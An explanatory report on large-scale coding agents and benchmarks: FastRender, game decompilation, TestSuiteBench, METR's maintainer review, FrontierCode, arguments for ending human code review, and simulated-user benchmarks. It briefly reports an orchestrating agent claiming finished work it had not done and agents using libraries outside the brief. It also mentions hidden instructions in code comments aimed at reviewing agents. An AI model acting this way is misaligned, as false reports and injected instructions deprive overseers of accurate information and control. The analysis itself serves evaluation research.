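The browser, called FastRender, began as a way to study how agents work together, and Cursor never meant people to use it. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, chose a browser because public standards specify in detail what a browser must do and anybody can see whether a page looks right. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the post that announced it in January, reports that the agents wrote over a million lines in close to a week. In an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. The agents had copies of the web standards, and at an earlier stage they also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images.

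Cursor did not publish the cost of building FastRender. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, worth several million dollars at list prices. That would be roughly 5,000 to 9,000 times as many as the compiler took.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several attempts to coordinate the agents. In the first, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in one shared file that only one of them could edit at a time. Agents did not always release the file, and 20 of them completed only as much work as one to three would have. They also avoided hard tasks, because no agent was responsible for the whole project. The compiler's agents also claimed tasks, but each claim was a separate file, so an agent had to give way only when another had claimed the same task.

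Lin then split the work among a planner that wrote the plan, an executor that handed out tasks to workers, and a judge that decided whether to go another round. Every round had to wait for its slowest worker. Merging the planner into the executor removed the wait but overloaded the executor. It began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim it had finished when it hadn't. In the final design, a root planner divides the project and writes no code. It can appoint subplanners for parts of the project, and they can appoint their own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested the task, noting any doubts and departures from the plan.

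Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. For the same reason, the system didn't require every change to leave the program in working order. Changes constantly introduced small errors, which other agents soon fixed. According to Lin, the error rate stayed low and steady, but a release would need a final pass to fix the remaining errors.

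This policy probably explains the most damaging outside finding. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported trying to build the browser on 16 January and getting 34 errors, then checking the last 100 changes and finding none that compiled cleanly. That result is compatible with Cursor's account. If errors come and go independently and five are present on average, a snapshot will be free of errors less than 1% of the time. At the peak rate of about 1,000 changes an hour, 100 changes cover only six minutes. The criticism of the announcement was still fair, since Cursor had pointed readers to the code without identifying a version that worked. Three days later, in a post named after Lin's, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison reported a successful build that showed pages legibly, with visible glitches.

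When Lin demonstrated the browser that month, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. The agents had also used outside libraries for tasks such as page layout, although the project was supposed to be built from scratch. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for the other agents. Lin told Willison that the instructions hadn't specified which parts the agents should write themselves.

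Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. They made corrections between runs by rewriting the instructions. When told to implement the standards, agents had gone deep into obscure features, so later versions of the instructions were clearer about priorities. Agents ignored speed until the instructions mentioned it and the system enforced time limits. A later run began with a list of forbidden libraries. The architecture of the first simple version could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. The week without intervention therefore came at the end of a longer period in which a person watched runs fail and worked out what the instructions should have said.

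Software Improvement Group, which rates companies' code quality, gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems it sees, and 2.1 for architecture. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-maintained program. It counted over three million lines of code in FastRender. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, called FastRender bloated and said that two other open-source browser projects do much more with about a million lines each.

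The larger browser's size was partly a result of the method. The critic embedding-shapes responded to it by spending three days building a browser with a single agent. Willison's *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (2026) reports that the resulting 20,000 lines of Rust could display web pages without any outside Rust libraries. This smaller browser does less, and its author steered the agent throughout, but three days of a person's attention seems to have replaced a large amount of computing.

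### Rebuilding video games function by function

Commercial video games ship as machine code, without the source code their developers wrote. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old games so that they can repair them, modify them or move them to new machines. Rebuilding one game used to take a volunteer team years. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* reported that hobbyists were using AI for this work. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the hobby.

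TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) attributes the agents' success to automatic checking. In the strictest kind of project, the rebuilt source must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. The agent takes one function, a small unit of the program, and writes source code that might have produced it. A script compiles this code with the compiler the developers used and compares the result with the original, instruction by instruction. The agent sees where they differ and tries again until they match. Functions not yet rebuilt stay in their original form, so the game keeps running throughout.

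The kernel test in the compiler project worked on the same principle, using GCC's files in place of the parts that the agents couldn't yet handle. Both projects split a huge job into thousands of small ones and checked each against a trusted original. Identical machine code behaves identically on every input, so an exact match covers even the cases that nobody thought to test. But it doesn't make the source readable. The names and comments that explained the code to its developers are usually missing from the finished game, and comparing machine code can't show whether the agent has guessed them well.

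### What a FrontierSWE score means

Showcase projects like these may be exceptional. FrontierSWE tests agents on similar work under equal conditions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, including rewriting git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a model to forecast the weather. An agent gets up to 20 hours per task and five attempts at each, and all models use the same minimal harness.

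Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on this version. This is an average of partial credit, not the share of projects completed. Each attempt earns between 0 and 100%, and the published figure is the average over the five attempts and all the tasks. An agent would score about 71% if it did 24 tasks perfectly and failed the other ten completely, or if it got 71% on every task and finished none of them. Partial credit makes sense for a weather model, because a forecast can always be better, but 71% on a replacement for git could mean a tool that nobody would trust with their files.

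The leaderboard also reports the best and worst of the five attempts. The worst is the more useful figure for someone who will run the agent once and use whatever it produces.

### Whether agents can write the missing tests

All these projects had something to measure progress against. The compiler had GCC, decades of test suites and plenty of existing C programs. The rebuilt games had the originals, and the FrontierSWE tasks come with a scoring method. The browser had detailed standards and some reference images, but fewer automatic checks that could reject a wrong change, and it turned out worse than the compiler. That comparison is only suggestive, since the two projects also differed in models, size and tolerance of errors.

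New software has no original to copy and no test suite. As Lattner puts it, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." If agents succeed because someone else has already defined success in a form a computer can check, the builds are weak evidence of how well agents would build a new product. Agents might instead write the tests themselves from the specification, and *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this.

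The benchmark uses 165 open-source command-line programs. For each, the agent gets a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words, and has to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The researchers run the agent's tests on the correct program and on an average of 74 faulty copies, each of which breaks one requirement. A test is valid if the correct program passes it. A faulty copy counts as caught if it fails at least one valid test. In a separate exercise, the same models build the program from the same specification, and the researchers run their own reference tests on the result.

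| Model | Faults caught | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed | Cost of writing tests, per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

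The best models understood the specifications. Nearly all their tests were valid, and their programs passed over 90% of the reference tests, but their test suites missed about half of the faults. If a program had 20 such faults and the tests caught 55% of them, nine would remain, and the developer would still see a long list of passed tests.

When the agents missed a fault, it was usually because they hadn't thought of the right input. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored the second. Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it. In another case, a program had to produce a script for one command shell, and the faulty copy produced one for a different shell. Opus 5 checked only that the script was long and mentioned the commands, so the wrong script passed. Combining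 three models' test suites helped little, catching 59% of the faults compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone by the same count.

Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote its tests. More of the tests were valid, but the share of faults they caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. This complicates the argument that agents depend on an existing program. An original can give the right answer for any input, but somebody still has to choose the inputs. For the compiler, Regehr's random programs supplied the inputs and established compilers supplied the answers, and Codex could fix the bugs once it had both. Random inputs are easy to generate for new software as well, but without an original they mainly reveal crashes, because there is no correct output to compare against.

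The agents built programs that were over 90% right without seeing any tests, so they can get close without a test suite. The difficulty is finding what is still wrong, as with the near misses in Zero2Repo. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous development of new software remains out of reach until agents can write strong tests, but the results support only this narrower conclusion.

The 55% also shouldn't be read as the chance of catching an ordinary bug. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and 73% of them each cause exactly one reference test to fail. Faults that agents introduce by accident may be broader and easier to notice. But the planted faults don't include misreadings that an agent repeats in its own tests.

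There is no human score for comparison either. The reference tests catch every fault, but only because the researchers discarded faults that those tests missed. A coding agent wrote the reference tests too, using each project's existing tests and the behaviour of its program, neither of which is available for new software. A professional tester with only the specification might also miss many of these faults.

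The benchmark's specifications are much more detailed than what developers usually write, which makes the task easier for the agents. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the faults with the researchers' specification and 4.0% with the project's own documentation. More computing helps, but the model still missed more than half the faults. Across the whole benchmark, it caught 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, which cost about five times as much.

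## Passing the tests and being accepted by a maintainer

Much professional programming is changing existing programs. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, either merges it or asks for corrections. A change is mergeable if it is good enough to merge as it stands. Passing the tests is only part of that, because maintainers may have to read, repair and extend the new code for years.

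The best-known test of agents on such work is SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 tasks based on real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether it has resolved the issue. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

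### What maintainers rejected

In March, METR (2026) reported an experiment in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one works on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one works on pytest, a testing tool. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

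The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although all of them were already in the projects. METR takes this as a measure of how much reviewers disagree and scores the agents relative to it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. The 95% range around 68% is about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A raw acceptance rate of 34% would become 62% using the lower figure and 42% using the higher one, so the gap would shrink or grow but not disappear.

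METR sorted the rejections by their main reason: the change did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for failure shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 was accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures came from poor code quality and fewer from failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

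The gap remained when METR applied a looser standard, so fussy reviewing does not explain it. Under this standard, a change was good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met it, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their automatic test scores.

The rejection rates come from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR could not establish whether the gap was widening or closing, because the apparent trend depended on which models it included. Current models are much stronger, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

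The conditions also differed from ordinary work. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas people usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. On the other hand, the maintainers overlooked the absence of tests they would normally have demanded, and the issues were small. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

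METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large factor.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Repeating METR's experiment would take up maintainers' time for every new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards once, so that software could apply them to any model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. Each task took over 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three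 years of full-time work for one person.

The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines. The rubric for grading its work is a list of weighted criteria. These cover whether the change solves the problem, breaks anything, touches only what it needs to, and follows the project's style and conventions, and whether the agent's own tests are good.

Ordinary tests and build tools check much of this. The grading software also runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passed before the fix can't show that the fix worked. Limits on the files and lines changed catch unnecessary edits. A language model checks readability and design by comparing the change with an instruction that the maintainer wrote.

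Automatic tests can also reject good work. When OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it cited a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. METR's maintainers found such an error on only one of the 27 issues they checked for it, but that sample was small and not random. To address this problem, FrontierCode has a language model adapt the tests to the agent's names and wording, then runs them normally.

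The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would stop a merge. A change that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the rubric's total weight carried by the criteria it meets. For example, if non-blocking style criteria carry 20% of the weight and a change fails half of them by weight but meets every other criterion, it scores 90%.

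A FrontierCode score is therefore not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. No change can score above 100%, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the average score. A model that averages 49% might clear every blocker on 58% of attempts and score about 85% on each of those.

Each author tested the rubrics by trying to pass them with a deliberately lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the original to see whether it would fail. According to Cognition, FrontierCode grades 81% fewer solutions incorrectly than SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

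### One change through the rubric

Lu and colleagues publish one task in full, from a C++ project called jsonschema. The program prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in the program. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use to report problems.

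Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new LOG_WARNING function. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error.

A test that reads the program's output can't distinguish the two versions, because LOG_WARNING also writes to standard error, so the user sees the same text. The agent's version also changes only the files it was supposed to. But it fails a criterion about how the code uses the new function, and because that criterion is a blocker, the score is zero.

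The maintainer's objection concerns a change that nobody has made yet. If the project later edited LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a log file, the maintainer's version would send whole messages there. The agent's version would send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen, and somebody would have to find every place where this happens.

The zero is the right score if nobody will review the change, but it greatly understates how much work the agent saved. Like METR's study, FrontierCode grades the first submission and gives the agent no chance to respond to review.

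### Scores on three versions

Cognition has revised the benchmark twice in five months, and each version uses a different scale. The original had a Main set of the 100 hardest tasks, which included a Diamond set of the 50 hardest.

| Version and set | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
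| 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Most of the almost fourfold difference between 13.4% in June and 49.1% for a model released in November comes from the choice of tasks and the revisions, rather than from better agents. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on version 1.0 Main, and *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.5% for the same model on 1.1 Main in July. The best score on 1.1 Main in October was 54.6%, a gain of about eight points in three months.

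Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder again. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the task mentions only one, the agent has to fix both.

The harder version also widened the gap between the models. Opus 5.5 lost about nine points between versions 1.1 and 2.0, while Kimi K3, a cheaper open-weight Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Based on the older version, a buyer could have thought Kimi K3 was nearly as good.

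### How far to trust a vendor's benchmark

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. A benchmark on which every model falls short also suits a company that sells help with software. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's newest model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, within one percentage point of the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

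Version 2.0 of the benchmark does not appear to favour Cognition's models. SWE-2 dropped to 23.9%, sixth of the eight models in Cognition's comparison. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 stayed about six points ahead of K3 on both versions, so nothing suggests that it had been fitted to the older tasks in particular.

FrontierCode 2.0 has some outside support. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, added it to its main index in October with a weight of 15% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company runs the 132 tasks itself, with three attempts at each, according to its page *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the company's result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon as 25.7% (杨, 2026). Cognition's own figure was 26.3%.

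This agreement shows that Cognition reported that score fairly, but not that the rubrics are right, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks and cheating-detection software. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page republishes Cognition's data, so it adds no further check.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether a blocker is reasonable. Ganhotra argues that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers and any hidden requirements the tests assume. FrontierCode only partly meets this standard. Cognition has described its quality control in detail and published one example, which contains a blocker that experienced programmers could disagree about.

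Another vendor, Specific Labs, found a similar shortfall on different code. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from companies' private programs, where agents have to follow each company's own conventions. The best combination, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but models can't have been trained on public copies of this code.

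### The argument for dropping human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argued that companies should stop requiring people to review every change. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, proposed having an independent agent review code written by another agent. People would step in only when the reviewing agent was uncertain or the change was high-risk, involved a new architecture or fell under regulations that require a named person to be responsible.

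The argument has three premises: agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people, having people review what agents write is unsustainable, and human review is no longer worthwhile. Monperrus draws on existing studies and presents no new experiment.

The second premise is right about review capacity. Monperrus cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. If agents tripled the amount of code and each change took as long to review as before, the same developers would spend 30 to 45% of their hours reviewing. Either changes would wait longer for review or people would read them less carefully.

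Monperrus argues that human review of agents' code provides no real assurance, because people approve code that looks correct and passes its tests. The main evidence for this is a 2015 paper on code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers were told that the changes had passed an automatic grader and still rejected many, sometimes because the code didn't resolve the issue. But METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had good reason to review carefully. A tired employee with 40 changes waiting might well do what Monperrus describes.

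The third premise, about cost, can't be true or false for all changes at once. A human review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a change still has a serious fault after the agents' checks, d is the chance that a person would catch it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review. If p is 5%, d is 40% and the review costs $50, human review is worthwhile when the fault would cost more than $2,500. A misaligned button costs less than that, and an error in a payment system can cost far more.

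Better agents lower p, as Monperrus says, but nobody has measured p or d for current agents. Monperrus mainly wants to end human review of routine changes. METR studied routine changes but used old models, while FrontierCode covers current models but uses unusually hard tasks. A direct test would give the same routine changes to a reviewing agent and to a maintainer, then count the faults each missed.

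### Defects, fit and accountability

Agents may be able to serve some purposes of review but not others. Monperrus lists finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. The paper's argument for the first premise does not address team awareness, and Monperrus later concedes that some informal exchange between colleagues would be lost.

Agents already do much of the search for defects. According to Monperrus, they review routine updates, reorganised code and added tests with little human involvement. During Cognition's audit of the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an agent found a security vulnerability that human reviewers had presumably missed, in code that an open-source project had already accepted. People at Cognition confirmed the vulnerability and reported it to the maintainers.

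The paper's evidence for this ability is weaker. Monperrus calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence, citing scores above 70% by late 2025. But SWE-bench measures whether agents can write a fix that passes tests, not whether they can find faults in someone else's code. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected many of the fixes that passed.

Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, and proposes requiring several different models to agree. That may help less than it appears to. In TestSuiteBench, combining three models' test suites caught few extra faults, though writing tests is a different job from reviewing code. An outsider could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. Monperrus concedes that this danger has no complete solution and does not arise with human reviewers.

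Reviewing for fit means checking whether a change belongs in the project, for instance whether it reuses existing functions and leaves the code easy to modify. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to protect a program's overall structure. That may be true of large decisions, but the LOG_WARNING fault is too small for anyone to anticipate in a design document, and only someone reading the individual change would notice it.

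FrontierCode shows that software, including language models, can check whether a change fits a project once a maintainer has written down what to look for. Writing this down took over 40 hours per task, even though the maintainer already knew the correct form of the change. A project's general style rules can be written once and reused for every change. But maintainers usually think of specific objections only when they read the code, so an agent working without them has to infer what the maintainer would object to. Opus 4.8 consistently made the same choice about LOG_WARNING, so a second copy asked to flag anything doubtful might well have flagged nothing.

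Better models do not provide accountability. If a change exposes customers' data, the customers, the company and perhaps a court will want to know who approved it. An agent can record what it checked and why it approved the change, probably more fully than a person would, but it can't pay damages or be disciplined. Monperrus would move ethical scrutiny to setting requirements and monitoring after release, and would keep a named person for regulated code. A company could extend that to all its code by making one person responsible for the rules agents follow when merging changes, without having that person read each change. That person would need to know how often the reviewing agents miss serious faults.

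## What happens when the specification is incomplete

The treasurer might skip her two-page specification and just ask an agent to merge her bank files. The agent would then have to guess the rule for duplicates or ask her. If it guessed wrong, she might notice the odd totals and send a correction, or she might not notice. A benchmark such as Zero2Repo can't measure any of this, because nobody speaks to the agent while it works.

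Agents are hard to compare on incomplete requests because the user's later messages depend on what the agent has done. Researchers can't replay an old conversation word for word, since "You edited the wrong file" makes no sense if the new agent edited the right one. One person also can't repeat a session with seven models without learning from the earlier ones. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user, so that different agents can go through the same session.

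### Replaying a recorded session

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, built a benchmark at Meta from recordings of real people working with coding agents. They started with 11,260 sessions, about half of them from a collection called SWE-chat, and kept 109, or just under 1%. Each session had to include several user messages and real changes to the code, and involve a public project whose earlier state they could restore. They dropped sessions in which the person wrote most of the final code, and those whose outcome depended on something outside the project, such as a live service. The remaining tasks have clear goals and checkable results, so they are tidier than the tasks people ordinarily give agents.

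The agent gets the user's original first message and the project as it stood at the time. A language model has already inferred from the user's later messages what the user wanted and what prompted each intervention. After each turn (one stretch of agent work between two human messages), the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. For example, if the original user complained because the agent changed the code before finding the cause of a bug, the simulator makes that complaint only if the new agent does the same.

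At the end, a language-model judge inspects the code, runs parts of it and scores it against the same weighted list of goals for every agent. A run counts as solved if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1.

Wu and colleagues also measure how much steering each agent needed:

User correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. In a nudge, the user only hints at this, for instance by asking whether the agent is sure that the fix works on Windows. Each correction scores 1 and each nudge 0.2, while new requirements, neutral questions and approvals score 0. A session with one correction, two nudges and three new requirements scores 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. The score reflects dissatisfaction with the agent's work, not the user's effort, because the three new requirements add nothing to it even though they may have taken longer to write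 than everything else.

### How much steering the agents needed

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the seven models, solving 63% of the tasks with an average of 1.38 correction points. MiniMax-2.7 did worst, solving 40% with 2.17 points. Each model attempted every task twice, and Opus 4.8 succeeded both times on only 52% of them.

The correlation between success and correction was −0.92, close to a perfect inverse relationship of −1. But with only seven models, the 95% range is wide, from about −0.54 to −0.99, and without MiniMax the correlation weakens to −0.81. Among the four models in the middle, the two with higher success rates needed slightly more correction. The relationship is also partly automatic, because an agent that gets more wrong gives the simulator more to correct. The results suggest that strong agents need less correcting than weak ones, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between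 two similar agents.

About 78% of the solutions from the original sessions passed (73 of the 93 that could be extracted). About 35% of the goals they missed were about how to work, such as explaining a bug before fixing it, which finished code can't show. Some recordings captured only part of the final work, and some of the original solutions were flawed. The 63% for Opus 4.8 is therefore better compared with 78% than with 100%, although an agent could in principle beat the original solutions.

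These results date from June, and developers have released much stronger models since. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them in October on 72 bug-fixing tasks. A simulated user starts with a complaint that may be vague or blame the wrong cause, then gives more information after each unsuccessful turn. This table shows the share of tasks that four of the eleven agents tested had solved after one, three and eight turns.

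| Model | First turn | Third turn | Eighth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% |

Astra finished the fix about one time in eight after a single message from the user, and about four times in five after further messages. Part of this rise is unavoidable, since 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the user reports only after the agent has fixed the first. The simulated user is also an unusually good supervisor. Hidden tests run after every turn, and the simulator uses the results to decide what to complain about. A real user might take weeks to notice the same faults. The last column therefore shows what agents can achieve when somebody reliably tells them what is still wrong.

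### The same task, whole or in pieces

Neither of these benchmarks shows how the agents would have done with a complete brief. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It comes from Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI, and uses 75 demanding tasks from three existing benchmarks. Agents attempted each task in two versions, both graded with the same tests. In one, the agent got the full specification and worked alone. In the other, a simulated user made a short, vague request, approved a quick plan, and then revealed the requirements one at a time while reviewing the code.

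The researchers modelled this user on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a terse senior developer who cares about exact details. The simulated user can search and read the agent's files but can't change them. A typical session had about seven user messages, and the longest had 27.

| Model | Solved, full brief | Solved, in pieces | Cost per attempt, full brief | Cost per attempt, in pieces |
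|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

The success rates of the two best models roughly halved. Each attempt also cost more, so the cost per solved task rose from about $10 to $44 for Opus 4.8. With only 75 tasks, the small drop for Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance, but the drops for the two best models are too large for that.

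The stronger models failed even though they found out most of what the user wanted. Their first plans often covered over 80% of the goals, and their code eventually addressed over 90%. Lack of information did explain the failures of Kimi K2.6, which usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say any more.

One task shows how much a good model can fill in when a request is short. Open Library, an online book catalogue, was creating duplicate author records, and the simulated user asked for imports to match authors by outside identifiers, such as Goodreads numbers, before falling back on names and dates. The user also briefly mentioned merging new identifiers into existing records and raising an error when identifiers conflict. GPT-5.5 explored the code and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 against the full specification. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored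 19. It covered the lookup in detail but neglected the merging and the conflicts.

To find out why attempts failed, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes in 287 unsuccessful runs. A run could have several causes:

- About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, where the agent had the requirement and understood it but wrote faulty code.
- Another third were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented.
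- About 14% were for misinterpretations or bad assumptions.
- About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned.
- The few remaining labels were for regressions, where a later change broke something that had worked.

Only the 12% are clear failures to obtain a requirement, and the researchers attribute those to the simulator. In one such case, the hidden tests called a function with one argument, but the user had described it only with two, so no agent could have known that the second had to be optional.

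Forgetting is more surprising, since the requirements were all in the conversation. In one run, the user asked that a program notify any consumer (a process that reads messages from a queue) whose subscription was cancelled. The user later asked for a way to promote one consumer over another and said that the demoted one should get the same notification. The agent built the promotion feature but left out the notification. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and reports that Astra is better at keeping track of both.

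### When the agent has to ask

The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT raises objections without being asked, but in *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), released in July, the agent has to ask the right questions. The benchmark has 480 projects in 12 programming languages, all based on existing open-source software. For each project, the researchers wrote a full requirements document, typically around 5,000 words long, then cut it to a request of about 200 words and stored the missing details as separate records. The agent starts without any of the project's code and can ask up to 16 questions. The simulated user may answer only from the records, so it can't invent requirements or give away the original code.

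The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the individual tests, but no model got more than 13 of the 480 projects completely right. Opus 4.8 uncovered about 70% of the hidden details, and GPT-5.5, which came second, uncovered about 74%.

Asking more questions didn't reliably help. On a subset of 50 small projects, the model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when it could ask 8 questions and 37.4% when it could ask 16. With 24 questions, it learned still more about the requirements, but its score fell to 34.4%.

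Peng and colleagues also gave the agent all the stored answers along with the short request at the start, so it didn't need to ask questions. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original requirements document, which suggests that the same information was less useful to them in fragments. A list of answers doesn't show which rules belong together or which matter most.

The largest improvement came from examples the agent could run. GLM-5.1 could already get sample inputs and outputs by requesting them. When the researchers instead put the same samples in its folder as ready-to-run files, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. It gathered slightly less information about the other requirements, but could check its work after every change.

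### Which corrections a better brief prevents

In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 failed about 73 of every 100 attempts when it received the requirements in pieces, and 49 when it had them all from the start. This suggests that a complete specification would have prevented roughly a third of the 73 failures. The rest would probably have happened anyway because the tasks were hard.

The causes of failure suggest that a written brief can prevent failures that come from unstated requirements and many that come from misinterpretation. In one misinterpretation, the user said that an object should store its errors as a tuple, a fixed list of values. When the agent's code received a tuple of errors, it treated the whole tuple as a single error. An example input with its expected result would have made the requirement clear. A brief might also help with forgetting, because the agent can reread it before submitting.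 But it would have done little for a run in which a counter of bytes sent stayed at zero, because the agent had understood the user's request for the counter and tried to build it.

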